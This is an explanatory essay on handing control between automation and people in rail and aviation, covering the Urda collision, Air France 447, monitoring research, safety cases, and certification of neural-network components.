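An unmanned aircraft can simply end its flight, but an airliner needs a backup that can land it. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German design for a cargo drone that ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it can't fly over a populated area.

Such a backup may be too complex to verify in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance proof with checks during operation, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. In simulated groups of F-16s, their method prevented collisions although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. Checks for collision avoidance can use the aircraft's positions and speeds. A landing system that depends on one camera has no equally independent measurement to check against, so if the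 camera fails, the aircraft needs another way to find the runway or a pilot who can take over.

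## Handing control to people when automation fails

When a protection system shuts down safely, somebody still has to move the trains or land the aircraft. They do it in a degraded mode, with some of the normal functions or protections out of service. A railway may spend very little time in degraded mode and still have most of its accidents there. Suppose a line has 10⁻⁹ collisions per hour with automatic train protection (ATP) and 10⁻⁵ without it, and ATP is out of service for one hour in 1,000. The average rate is

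0.999 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.001 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁸,

so about 91% of the collisions happen in the 0.1% of hours without protection. Making normal operation ten times safer would cut the total by only about 8%.

### The Urda collision, 28 October 2026

Spain's Madrid–Seville high-speed line uses LZB, a German train protection system from the 1980s that monitors trains continuously and can brake them. LZB is conventional equipment, and the Toledo train accident did not involve AI. When LZB failed near Urda, in Toledo province, the trains stopped, as they should when protection is lost. *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster* (González, 2026) reports that the control centre then authorised traffic to resume under lineside signals.

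Two trains were heading for Seville. Iryo 6076, carrying 152 people, was standing at the signal before Urda station, and AVE 2080, run by the state operator Renfe and carrying 386, was behind it. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) summarises the first note from AITAT, Spain's transport accident investigator. The drivers and the control centre at Atocha station in Madrid were exchanging *telefonemas*, formal written messages sent remotely. *Urda rail investigation reveals third train continued on opposite track* (Sáiz-Pardo, 2026) adds details from a preliminary reconstruction.

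| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 08:31 | LZB fails | AITAT's first note |
| 08:36 | The control centre authorises the AVE to restart | Preliminary reconstruction |
| 08:43 | First clear sign that the AVE is moving | Preliminary reconstruction |
| About 08:48 | The Iryo's driver reports that she is still stopped | Recordings; time inferred |
| 08:51 | The AVE reaches about 236 km/h, 8 km from the Iryo | Preliminary reconstruction |
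| 08:53 | The AVE hits the Iryo at an estimated 160–200 km/h | AITAT's first note |

The collision killed 69 people and injured more than 200. A month later, the death toll had not changed and about 20 people were still in hospital, according to Bustos's *Un mes de la tragedia de Urda* (2026).

The AVE's driver queried the instruction by asking whether to run normally, and the control centre said yes, according to the recordings described in Diario de Navarra's *Los audios del accidente de tren en Urda* (2026). The driver of another train, given a similar instruction, refused to run at normal speed. The control centre accepted that objection, according to El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda para investigar* (2026). The second driver compared the instruction with the rules, while the AVE's driver asked the control centre to confirm its own instruction, which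 provided no independent information.

The Iryo driver's report came 12 minutes after that exchange. If the exchange was the 08:36 authorisation, the control centre then had about five minutes left to stop the AVE. Igea (2026), in *Why did the alarms at Atocha's control post not go off*, says at least five people should have been monitoring the two trains and gives a stopping distance of three kilometres from 250 km/h. At 08:51, the AVE still had about 5 km to go, a little over a minute at its speed, before it was too late to stop.

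The lineside signals may have been unable to prevent the collision. Bustos reports that both trains had apparently stopped in the same block, the stretch of track between two signals. If so, no signal stood between them, and the rules required the AVE to run on sight, slowly enough to stop short of anything its driver could see. *La colisión se produjo a una velocidad que se estima* (De la Torre, 2026) puts the limit at 40 km/h. LZB could safely keep two trains in one long block because it supervised the distance between them, but the signals could protect the trains from each other only once they were in separate blocks.

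AITAT's first note attributes the collision to a chain of failures, instructions and actions that no remaining safeguard interrupted. It doesn't explain why LZB failed, why the control centre gave the instruction or why nobody corrected it. When AITAT wrote the note, it had not interviewed the drivers or signallers, and it still needed data from the on-board recorder to establish the exact speed. In late November all hypotheses were still open, and a final report was due within about a year. *It wasn't one person who failed, the whole system has failed* (Rosas, 2026) quotes engineers who blame poor maintenance and spare parts taken from other sections of the line, though this is their opinion rather than a finding.

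The rules were hard to change quickly. On 1 November Renfe sent its drivers an order to stay below 40 km/h if LZB fails, and stressed that permission to restart "does not authorise" passing any signal (RTVE, *Renfe envía una consigna obligatoria a sus maquinistas para limitar la velocidad*, 2026). Six days later El Español's *Renfe aún no ha aplicado las nuevas consignas para los maquinistas* (2026) reported that the order had not taken effect and wasn't final. By 17 November, Spain's rail safety agency had set out three measures for drivers, control centres and operators, according to Cuéllar del Rey's *Estos son los nuevos protocolos de seguridad ferroviario ante un fallo* (2026).

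### Air France 447, 1 June 2009

An aircraft's crew can't stop and ask for instructions when the automation fails. The 2012 final report by the French accident investigator, the BEA, describes how an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings at 35,000 feet after ice crystals blocked its pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three sets of probes, but the ice affected them together.

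As designed, the computers disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust when the airspeed readings disagreed, and switched the flight controls to simpler rules without the usual stall protection. The crew could have kept the aircraft flying by holding a known pitch and thrust until the readings returned, which they did within about a minute. Instead, the co-pilot at the controls pulled back, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed.

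A continuous stall warning began less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the disconnection, when the aircraft was already falling at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. By then the warning had become misleading. The computers rejected angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed was below 60 knots, which silenced the warning in the deepest part of the stall. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could raise the speed enough to set off the warning again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

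The BEA found that neither co-pilot had high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Other crews had also survived similar losses of airspeed readings, so the accident is weak evidence that pilots in general can't handle such a failure. As with the 737 MAX, the design relied on a response that the crew did not give. The accident better supports the conclusion that a correct disconnection doesn't by itself return the aircraft to safe control.

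### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, including taking over when something unexpected happens. Automation also tends to erode what the operator needs in order to take over.

An operator who takes over from automation needs skill, which fades without practice, and knowledge of how the process behaves, which people learn largely by controlling it. The operator also needs to know what is happening now. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. The Air France crew had less than a minute before the continuous stall warning, and the Atocha signallers had to deal with several trains at once. Sáiz-Pardo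 reports that the LZB failure affected six trains over about 63 km.

Taking over from automation gets harder as it becomes more reliable, because people get less practice when failures are rare. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also doubted that people could usefully check a computer's decisions in real time if designers had installed it because it made those decisions better than people could.

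Bainbridge wrote about conventional automation, but her argument applies at least as strongly to learned components. When LZB failed, the trains stopped, and the Airbus autopilot disconnected with an alarm. But a neural network that misses a person on the track may give no warning, so the supervisor has to notice the failure before taking over.

### Experiments on monitoring and takeover

Experiments support most of Bainbridge's argument. Only the last study in the table involved a learned component, and it comes from medicine.

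| Study | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mackworth, 1948 | Watching a pointer for an occasional double jump | People missed about 16% of signals in the first half-hour and 26% in the second |
| Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993 | Monitoring an automated system while doing two other tasks | People detected about 33% of failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied |
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999 | A simulated flight task with an automated aid | When the aid missed an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for people without an aid |
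| Eriksson and Stanton, 2017 | Resuming control of an automated car in a simulator, without urgency | Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds |
| Budzyń and colleagues, 2025 | Colonoscopy without AI, before and after doctors began using AI in other examinations | The share of examinations that found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |

In the 1993 experiment, people detected nearly all the failures when monitoring was their only task. This suggests that when they had other tasks, they missed failures because they had moved their attention to whatever seemed to need it more. The finding is especially relevant to drivers and pilots, who usually have other work to do.

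If a detector misses one person in 1,000 and a supervisor notices a third of those misses, the combined system still misses one in 1,500. An engineer who assumed that the supervisor would catch 99% of the misses would calculate one in 100,000. The experiment doesn't give the correct catch rate for train drivers, but it does show why engineers shouldn't assume one.

Wrong advice is another problem. Skitka and colleagues also gave participants incorrect recommendations that other, reliable instruments contradicted. They followed about 65% of them.

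Takeover times should be interpreted with care, because a person can take the controls before understanding the situation. At 72 km/h, a train would travel between 38 and 514 metres in the times Eriksson and Stanton measured, and would then need another 240 metres to stop, as in the earlier example. People usually react faster in an emergency, but a fast reaction can be wrong, as it was on Air France 447.

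Pilots appear to lose some skills more than others when they rely on automation. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying held up fairly well, even though many seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Training focused on hand-flying could therefore miss the skills that have faded most.

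These experiments are limited because many participants were students or ordinary drivers, and the failures came far more often than they would at work. The medical study was observational, so a change in patients might explain part of the drop. Trained railway staff could do better than students, but they may wait years for a failure that the students met within an hour. The direction of the effect is well established, but researchers have to measure its size for a particular job with the people who do that job.

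### Designing the degraded mode

Designers can make a system less dependent on one person's response. For a railway, the most effective measure is probably a speed limit that a second system enforces. The table shows the effect a 40 km/h limit would have had at Urda. The stopping distance at that speed comes from the braking formula given earlier, with the same illustrative values, and the other two distances are Igea's.

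| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Time to cross 63 km |
|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 84 m | 95 minutes |
| 200 km/h | At least 2 km | 19 minutes |
| 250 km/h | 3 km | 15 minutes |

A driver can usually see far enough to stop at 40 km/h, but this is impossible on most track at 200 km/h, so the train then depends entirely on the instruction being right. A written speed limit helps only if the driver and signaller both apply it, and one apparently already existed at Urda. On-board equipment could enforce the limit using only the measured speed, so it would be simple to verify and independent of the failed trackside system. Many metros already have a restricted manual mode of this kind.

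The speed limit delays trains, and if every failure adds more than an hour to a journey, staff will be under pressure to bypass it. A reasonable compromise is to enforce 40 km/h until the train passes a signal that shows the next block is clear. The limit would then apply where two trains may share a block, and the signals would protect the train after that. Renfe's draft order also required an empty block ahead, according to El Español's *Renfe refuerza la seguridad en el AVE Madrid-Sevilla con un protocolo* (2026).

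Software can also check people's instructions. If a signaller tried to authorise normal running into an occupied block, a message system connected to the train detection equipment could stop the instruction from being sent. This works only if train detection remains available when ATP fails, so the two should not share a power supply or computer. Staff would also need a way to override the system when it wrongly shows a block as occupied, preferably with a second person's approval and a speed limit that stays in force.

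The people taking over also need to know which protections they have lost. On Air France 447, a message showed that the control rules had changed, and one pilot read it aloud, but neither pilot seems to have acted on what it meant. A message such as "Stall protection lost: hold this pitch and thrust" would be more useful than the name of a control mode. For a train driver, the equivalent might be "No protection from the train ahead: maximum 40 km/h". The display has to be reliable, because one that wrongly showed a protection as active could be worse than no display.

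Practice should include unexpected emergencies. In 2013 Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they had trained for. The pilots did well when the emergency came in the familiar training format, but their responses were slower and more varied when it came unexpectedly. A railway could rehearse a protection failure with several trains stopped in awkward positions, an unclear instruction from the control centre and a driver who can't restart. Drivers also need to be sure that nobody will punish them for refusing an instruction. At Urda, one driver's refusal prevented a train from running at normal speed without protection.

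The last option is to stop the service, which removes the risk of a collision but can strand passengers, with the dangers described earlier. Stopping is most attractive when trains can first reach a platform while some protection still works. Operators should decide in advance how long trains may wait and who can authorise them to move, because a tired signaller handling several stopped trains would struggle to work this out.

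### Trains with no staff on board

A GoA 4 train has no driver, so control room staff are the ones who may have to take over unexpectedly. A remote operator may have to control a train without feeling its movement or seeing the whole track, while also attending to other trains. If one computer failure stops the entire line, all its trains need human help at once.

Suppose 30 trains stop and the operator has five mobile staff. If each needs 20 minutes to reach a train and drive it to a platform, clearing the line takes two hours, or one hour with ten staff. An operator that removes drivers to save money still has to pay for enough people to recover from a failure. Those people will rarely drive in ordinary service, so the operator also has to schedule practice for them.

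Designers can avoid many of these handovers by building automatic fallbacks. A train that loses its exact position could move forward at walking speed until it finds a transponder, if the trackside system has reserved the track ahead. If the train can't confirm that the track is clear, it should stay where it is. A machine-learning obstacle detector might eventually help a remote operator decide whether to move the train, but the research on automated advice suggests that the operator would often trust it too much.

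Running trains without staff on board can also remove a last chance to intervene. In June 2019 a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers about 25 metres away, injuring at least 14 people. The fault was in conventional equipment. An attendant might have pressed an emergency stop, but there was too little time to count on that. A check that compared the train's actual direction with the commanded one could have applied the brakes much faster. The line resumed service within days with human drivers, which was possible only because the operator still had people qualified to drive.

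### Keeping or removing the human role

People sometimes save a system in ways its designers did not plan. Examples include the driver who refused to run the train normally and the off-duty pilot who helped the earlier Lion Air crew. Both cases are good reasons to keep someone who can question an instruction. Accident records undercount such cases because a driver who prevents a collision seldom appears in an investigation.

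The opposing argument is that these people also make mistakes every day in normal service, while the failures they are there to handle are rare. A driver who prevents one accident in degraded mode but causes two by misreading signals makes the railway less safe. It can therefore be right to remove the driver's role in normal operation, even if the driver is useful in an emergency. This argument is fairly strong for a metro with closed track, because the train can stop and wait for help.

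The case for removing human operators is much weaker for airliners than for metros. EASA-commissioned research concluded in 2025 that operations with one pilot at the controls during cruise could not yet be shown to be as safe as those with two. Air France 447 can be used to argue either side, because two pilots were at the controls and neither recovered the aircraft, but a pilot alone would have had even less help. Until an automated backup can fly and land the aircraft after the main system fails, removing a pilot takes away a means of recovery without replacing it.

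Whether to hand control to a person depends on whether they would have independent information, enough time and recent practice. A driver at 40 km/h with a clear view has the information and the time, and regular drills can provide the practice. A supervisor who watches the same camera image as a neural network, at a speed that leaves three seconds to react, has almost none of these. Leaving that supervisor in place mainly shifts blame to them after an accident. Lowering the speed, adding an independent sensor or letting the train stop itself would be safer.

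## Approving the system and keeping it safe in service

An approver has to decide whether the tests, proofs, monitors and plans for failure together make a system safe enough to carry passengers. The approver may need to revisit that decision, because faults appear in service and developers keep changing the software.

### A safety case for an obstacle detector

A safety case sets out what the developer claims, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects the two. Suppose a railway wants to add a camera and a neural network that warn a main-line driver about people on the track, while the driver still does the braking. The main claim might be that, in daylight with at least a kilometre of visibility, the train is no more likely to hit someone with the system than with the driver alone. That claim depends on several smaller ones.

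| Claim | Evidence | Doubt an assessor should raise |
|---|---|---|
| The detector warns about a person in time on 9,999 approaches out of 10,000 | 30,000 separate approaches without a miss | Did the approaches cover enough places, people and weather? Did developers use them to choose the network? |
| It gives warnings only in the stated conditions | Tests at dusk, in fog and with a dirty lens | Can it recognise dusk reliably? |
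| The network on the train is the one that passed the tests | Identical outputs on the train's computer | Has anyone changed the camera or compiler since? |
| Drivers keep looking at the track | Simulator trials in which the detector misses someone | Did drivers expect a failure? Would they behave the same after a year? |
| The railway will notice if the detector gets worse | Monitoring plan and fault reports | Who would notice a person the detector missed? |

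The argument has to show why the evidence is enough, for example because the 30,000 approaches resemble those in service. If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the five claims and the doubts about them are unrelated, the assessor should be only 77% confident that all five are true (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77).

The claim about drivers is probably the weakest. Suppose a driver alone reacts too late to one person in 100. In daylight the detector misses so few people that the train is safer even if the driver stops looking. But if the detector misses one person in ten at dusk, and a driver who has come to rely on it misses one in five, together they miss one in 50, twice as many as the driver alone. Switching the detector off at dusk makes this worse, unless the driver starts looking carefully again.

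Safety cases can also become paperwork that nobody questions. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that its safety case had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. An assessor should therefore look for ways each claim could be false, and the developer should have to respond to each challenge in writing.

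### Who checks whom

In aviation, the regulator grants approval, but the manufacturer's staff do much of the checking. The FAA authorises companies to choose employees who approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf. In Europe, EASA approves the manufacturer's design organisation, which must have its designs checked by engineers who did not produce them.

A railway usually hires an independent safety assessor, and a public authority then decides whether service can begin. MTR Corporation's *MTR Announces Launch of East Rail Line New Signalling System* (2021) describes two outside advisers on the Hong Kong project, one who assessed safety and one who reviewed reliability and technical maturity. Hong Kong's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department had to be satisfied before passengers could use the system.

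In both industries, the company being checked pays many of the people who check it. The main defence is that the company's engineers understand the design best. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told Congress that doing all the work itself would take the agency about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The arrangement can work if the regulator knows which decisions to keep for itself, but the FAA failed to do this with MCAS.

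### How delegation failed with MCAS

Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6°. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5°. When the FAA staff responsible for pilot training agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, some of them still believed that it operated only at high speed.

An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing had wrongly classed an unwanted activation as "major", so the system received less attention than a potentially catastrophic one would have, and the error was less likely to be corrected.

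The employees acting for the FAA also depended on Boeing for their pay and careers. In a 2016 Boeing survey, later published by a congressional committee, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020:

- The FAA must approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with that work can face penalties.
- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can operate a safety-critical function without a command from the pilots.
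- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.

The last two changes address the MCAS failure directly. However, an FAA engineer with full information still has to recognise when an assumption is unrealistic. Employees may also still be under pressure. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them.

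### The rules on AI in December 2026

Neither the FAA nor EASA has finished certification rules for learned components. Existing safety rules still apply to these components, so a neural network whose failure could cause a catastrophe must meet the same target as any other equipment.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| US and European aircraft certification rules | In force | Yes |
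| EU AI Act | In force, applying in stages | Yes, but mostly through separate transport rules for aircraft and main-line trains |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | No |
| EASA's concept papers | Guidance | No |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft industry standard | No |
| FAA's AI safety roadmap | Published plan | No |
| EN 50716 for railway software | Published standard | Not by itself, but contracts and authorities often require it |

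In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI across aviation. A planned second proposal will fit those specifications into the rules for particular activities, such as aircraft design, flight operations and air traffic control. EASA intends to amend 17 sets of rules, so the general specifications will have little practical effect until much of that work is done.

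In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA favours introducing AI gradually, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes networks that stop learning before they enter service from systems that keep learning afterwards, which are much harder to assess. The FAA can set special conditions for a particular aircraft when its existing rules don't cover a new feature.

SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing the main industry standard. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and do not learn in service. It can't be used for anything above development assurance level (DAL) C, and it leaves out human factors. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the two bodies then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard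 as a draft. A report on worked examples, which developers may need in order to apply the standard, is due in June 2027.

Level C also appears to be the highest level that anyone has publicly demonstrated for a learned component. *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that reads airport signs and uses two different neural networks to meet the level C objectives. The paper's argument that the system meets them depends on the two networks not missing the same signs. The system was a research demonstration, and no regulator approved it for service. No regulator appears to have announced approval of a learned component at level C or above for an airliner.

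### The EU AI Act and the railways

The EU AI Act treats many safety components as high-risk, but exempts aircraft and main-line trains from most of its direct duties on developers. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new aviation and railway rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to as late as August 2028. The delay would matter less for aircraft and main-line trains, because their developers are waiting for the transport rules.

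A neural network in a metro's protection system appears to fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. The Act applies to main-line trains through the EU's railway interoperability directive, which doesn't cover metros, and its separate list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not rail. National safety authorities would still have to accept the neural network.

Railway standards are further behind than aviation's, since EN 50716 still marks machine learning as "not recommended". In *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* (2022), Peleska, Haxthausen and Lecomte concluded that assessors could instead evaluate some driverless freight and metro trains under UL 4600, an American standard that requires a safety case for autonomous vehicles. They based this on a thought experiment, which shows that the route is plausible but not that an authority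 would accept it.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

Once a system is in service, a defect should lead to a report, a judgement of how serious it is, a temporary limit if needed, and a tested fix. Airbus and EASA took these steps unusually quickly in 2025, after a fault in the A320 family's conventional flight control equipment.

On 30 October a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark briefly pitched down without a command from the pilots. At least 15 people went to hospital after the aircraft diverted to Tampa. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight control computer. EASA judged that the resulting elevator movement could overstress the airframe in the worst case.

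On 28 November, 29 days after the incident, EASA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before carrying passengers again. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. Most only needed to return to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours, but some older aircraft needed new hardware. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the work.

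The fix was quick because a proven earlier version already existed. Developers of machine-learning components should also keep the last approved neural network ready to reinstall, though it may not suit cameras or metro lines introduced since it was approved.

### The 737 MAX guidance fault of 2026

The 737 MAX fault went through the same steps far more slowly. Ostrower (2026) reports in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* that the fault first appeared in operation with the Canadian airline WestJet in November 2024. Boeing warned other airlines in August 2026, 21 months later.

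The fault is in the flight management computer's conventional software. Johnsson (2026) explains in *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard* that it can appear when pilots abandon a landing and then change the programmed route. The autopilot may drop the mode that follows the planned vertical path and switch to a simpler way of controlling pitch. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* describes the circumstances as rare.

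On 2 October an FAA review board decided that the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and the indications are clear. The agency chose to issue an information bulletin, which The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet* describes as non-mandatory. Boeing gave airlines procedures for handling the fault while it developed a permanent software change, according to Ryan's *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (2026).

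The decision is easier to defend than the original classification of MCAS, because this fault removes some automatic guidance, whereas MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. But it still assumes that pilots will notice a change of mode during one of the busiest parts of a flight. In 2013 the crew of Asiana flight 214 didn't notice that the automatic throttle had stopped maintaining their speed, and their Boeing 777 crashed at San Francisco, killing three people. The FAA could test its assumption by triggering the fault unexpectedly in a simulator while crews handle a route change and radio calls.

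The delay in telling other airlines is harder to justify, even if the fault is minor, because a pilot who has read about an odd mode change will probably recognise it sooner. Airlines had also found other problems in the newer software, and Ostrower reports that US carriers chose to keep a version almost ten years old. That was a reasonable precaution, but the new MAX 7 and MAX 10 need the newer software. United told reporters that it would not accept new aircraft with it installed.

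Other countries' regulators can provide a further check by reviewing an aircraft themselves. In early December, Canada's regulator expected to approve the MAX 10 within weeks, according to *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026).

### Hong Kong's East Rail defect

A temporary measure can create false confidence if nobody tests it, as MTR learned in 2020 while preparing new Siemens signalling for Hong Kong's East Rail line.

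The supervision system sets routes using its own record of where each train is. During a night test in May, that record lagged behind the trains' actual positions. The system then behaved as if a train had not yet entered its route, and set the same route again. The next train could follow that route and end up on the wrong branch, or several trains could block each other. Automatic train protection (ATP) and the interlocking, which are separate systems, would still have kept the trains apart.

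| Date in 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 May | A test reveals the fault |
| 12 May | Siemens and MTR rate it "medium", to be fixed after opening |
| 4 June | Siemens proposes new software for 15 September, three days after the planned opening |
| 7 August | Siemens "strongly" suggests changing a logging setting before opening |
| 17 August | MTR signs a second declaration that the system is ready, without mentioning the fault |
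| 8 September | An MTR panel postpones the logging change until after opening |
| 10 September | Journalists ask about wrong routes, and MTR's executives learn of the fault |
| 11 September | MTR postpones the opening |

The logging change was meant to relieve an overloaded processor. Simulations in August showed no notable improvement, but Siemens kept recommending the change and MTR staff kept planning around it. MTR then turned to a manual procedure. Staff opposed the first version because it would have required someone to watch a screen for 19 hours.

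The later technical investigation found that the actual cause was a routine Siemens had added to give controllers extra information about train faults. The routine sent far more data than the processor could handle. Siemens turned the routine off, installed a faster computer and changed the route-setting software. MTR then tested these changes on the line at night.

The retests revealed two more faults, each of which sent a train to the wrong platform. The second arose because Siemens had installed software updates in the wrong order and used an incorrect version, and MTR had not checked the installation. Installing a fix therefore needs as much control as writing it. The line's new signalling entered service in February 2021, after the safety assessor confirmed that the fixes worked.

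MTR and its investigation panel classed the fault as a reliability problem, and the safety assessor agreed. That classification seems correct for the wrong routes, but the same delay could also produce false alarms that a train had passed a stop signal. Staff who see many false alarms may respond more slowly to a real one. Because nobody called the fault a safety issue, MTR didn't consult the assessor at first. It also didn't consult the reliability reviewer, who worked in the same office.

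### The US air traffic outage of November 2026

On 13 November 2026 a fault in conventional network equipment stopped departures across the United States for almost five hours. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds overloaded older equipment, disrupting radar and radio links at 17 of the 22 centres that handle high-altitude traffic. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. The FAA found no sign of a cyberattack and said its new AI-related data system, SMART, was not involved.

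The unwanted traffic came from two sites, in Arkansas and Texas. The contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site that day. The network stabilised once L3Harris blocked both sites. The FAA then temporarily turned off the broadcast function on the routers at those sites and on about 60 similar routers elsewhere.

The explanation has changed several times. The day after the outage, *FBI probes software update behind US ground stop* (Stan, 2026) relayed reports that a network update was to blame. On 30 November L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between old and new routers, and it has asked the manufacturer to change the software, according to ABC News' *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide* (2026). The router's maker, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, had said the device worked as the installer configured it.

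On 1 December the FAA's head said the preliminary root cause was a "bad installation". ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) quotes him as saying that a fault in the main fibre line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. These accounts could all be partly true, since a damaged line may have triggered a weakness in how the two types of router interact. In that case, changing only the installation procedure would not fix the weakness.

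Technicians had installed the same type of router at least 68 times without trouble. With 95% confidence, 68 successes show only that fewer than about 4% of installations will fail. This estimate assumes that the next site resembles the earlier ones, which may not have had a damaged fibre line. The outage affected backup links as well as primary ones, so testing the new router with a faulty line on an isolated network first would have been safer.

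### What retraining should trigger

Retraining can change a network's output for any image, so a retrained network should count as a new version and need approval before it enters service. How much work developers must repeat depends on what they changed.

| Change | Minimum work before release |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Review the new data, repeat the full test on unseen examples, and compare both versions in each condition |
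| New compiler, processor or number format | Compare outputs on the vehicle's computer, and repeat the full test if they differ |
| New camera or camera position | Collect new images and test on the vehicle |
| New line, speed or weather | Revise the operational design domain, the data and the safety assessment |

Developers should look at individual mistakes as well as the total. Suppose the old network missed nine people in a test and the new one misses six. If the old network detected four of those six, all of them in rain, the new version may be worse in rain despite its better score. The developers should find out why it missed those four before installing it.

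The railway or airline can then run the new network alongside the old one without letting the new one control anything. Engineers examine the cases where the two disagree, which takes much less work than checking every image. They also need to check a sample of the cases where the two agree, since both networks may miss the same person.

Requiring full approval for each update could discourage developers from fixing known weaknesses. The US medical regulator, the FDA, lets makers of AI devices agree with it in advance which changes they may make and how they will test them. A similar arrangement could suit a detector that is updated each winter with new images from the same line. It would be less suitable for a change that extends the conditions in which the detector works.

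### How drift is noticed

A network can become less reliable without any change to its software. Its camera may get dirty or move slightly, new platform lighting may alter the images, or passengers may start riding a kind of scooter that was not in its training data. Engineers call this drift. EASA advises authorities to ask applicants how they will detect drift after approval.

Waiting for a detector to miss people is too slow a way to find out that it has become less reliable. Suppose 50 trains each run 5,000 hours a year, and someone is on the track once in 10,000 train hours. The fleet encounters about 25 people a year. If the detector's miss rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100, the railway will wait four years on average for the first miss, and that miss may go unrecorded if the driver stops in time.

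Engineers therefore need to measure the network's performance on something that appears more often. If the network also detects signal posts, they can compare its detections with the track map. Suppose the fleet passes 10,000 posts a day and the network normally misses ten. If engineers investigate whenever it misses 20 or more in a day, ordinary variation will cause a false alert about once in 290 days. If the miss rate doubles, they will probably notice within two or three days.

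This would reveal a dirty lens, but not necessarily a problem with scooters. The railway could also compare the camera with radar, track changes in brightness and contrast, and place dummies beside a closed track every few months. It should decide in advance how to respond if any of these checks finds a problem, such as by reducing speed or switching the detector off. Otherwise staff may treat the alert as another "medium" problem to fix later.

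### Strict approval and the cost of delay

Strict approval can lead to deaths if it delays a system that would prevent accidents. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16s has saved roughly one pilot a year since 2014, so each year of earlier service might have saved another. In 2015 an Amtrak train derailed on a curve in Philadelphia, killing eight people. The NTSB concluded that positive train control, the American form of automatic train protection, would have prevented the accident. Cost and a shortage of radio frequencies had slowed its installation more than strict approval had, but a delay caused by approval would have had the same result.

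More testing is worthwhile when it would save more lives than would be lost through the delay. Suppose a new system would save five lives a year, and a hidden fault in it could cause an accident that kills 200. If another year of testing cuts the chance of that accident from 5% to 1%, it saves eight lives on average, more than the five lost through the delay. If it cuts the chance only from 2% to 1%, it saves two, and the delay is not justified. However, nobody can estimate such percentages accurately for a new learned component, and a company that wants to sell the component has a reason to choose favourable ones.

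How strict approval should be also depends on how safe the existing system is. Airliners with conventional flight controls already have very few accidents, so replacing those controls with a neural network could save few lives and put many at risk, which clearly justifies strict approval. Delay can also do little harm when the old system still works. East Rail's passengers lost very little service while MTR spent five months fixing the line's new signalling, because trains kept running on the old equipment.

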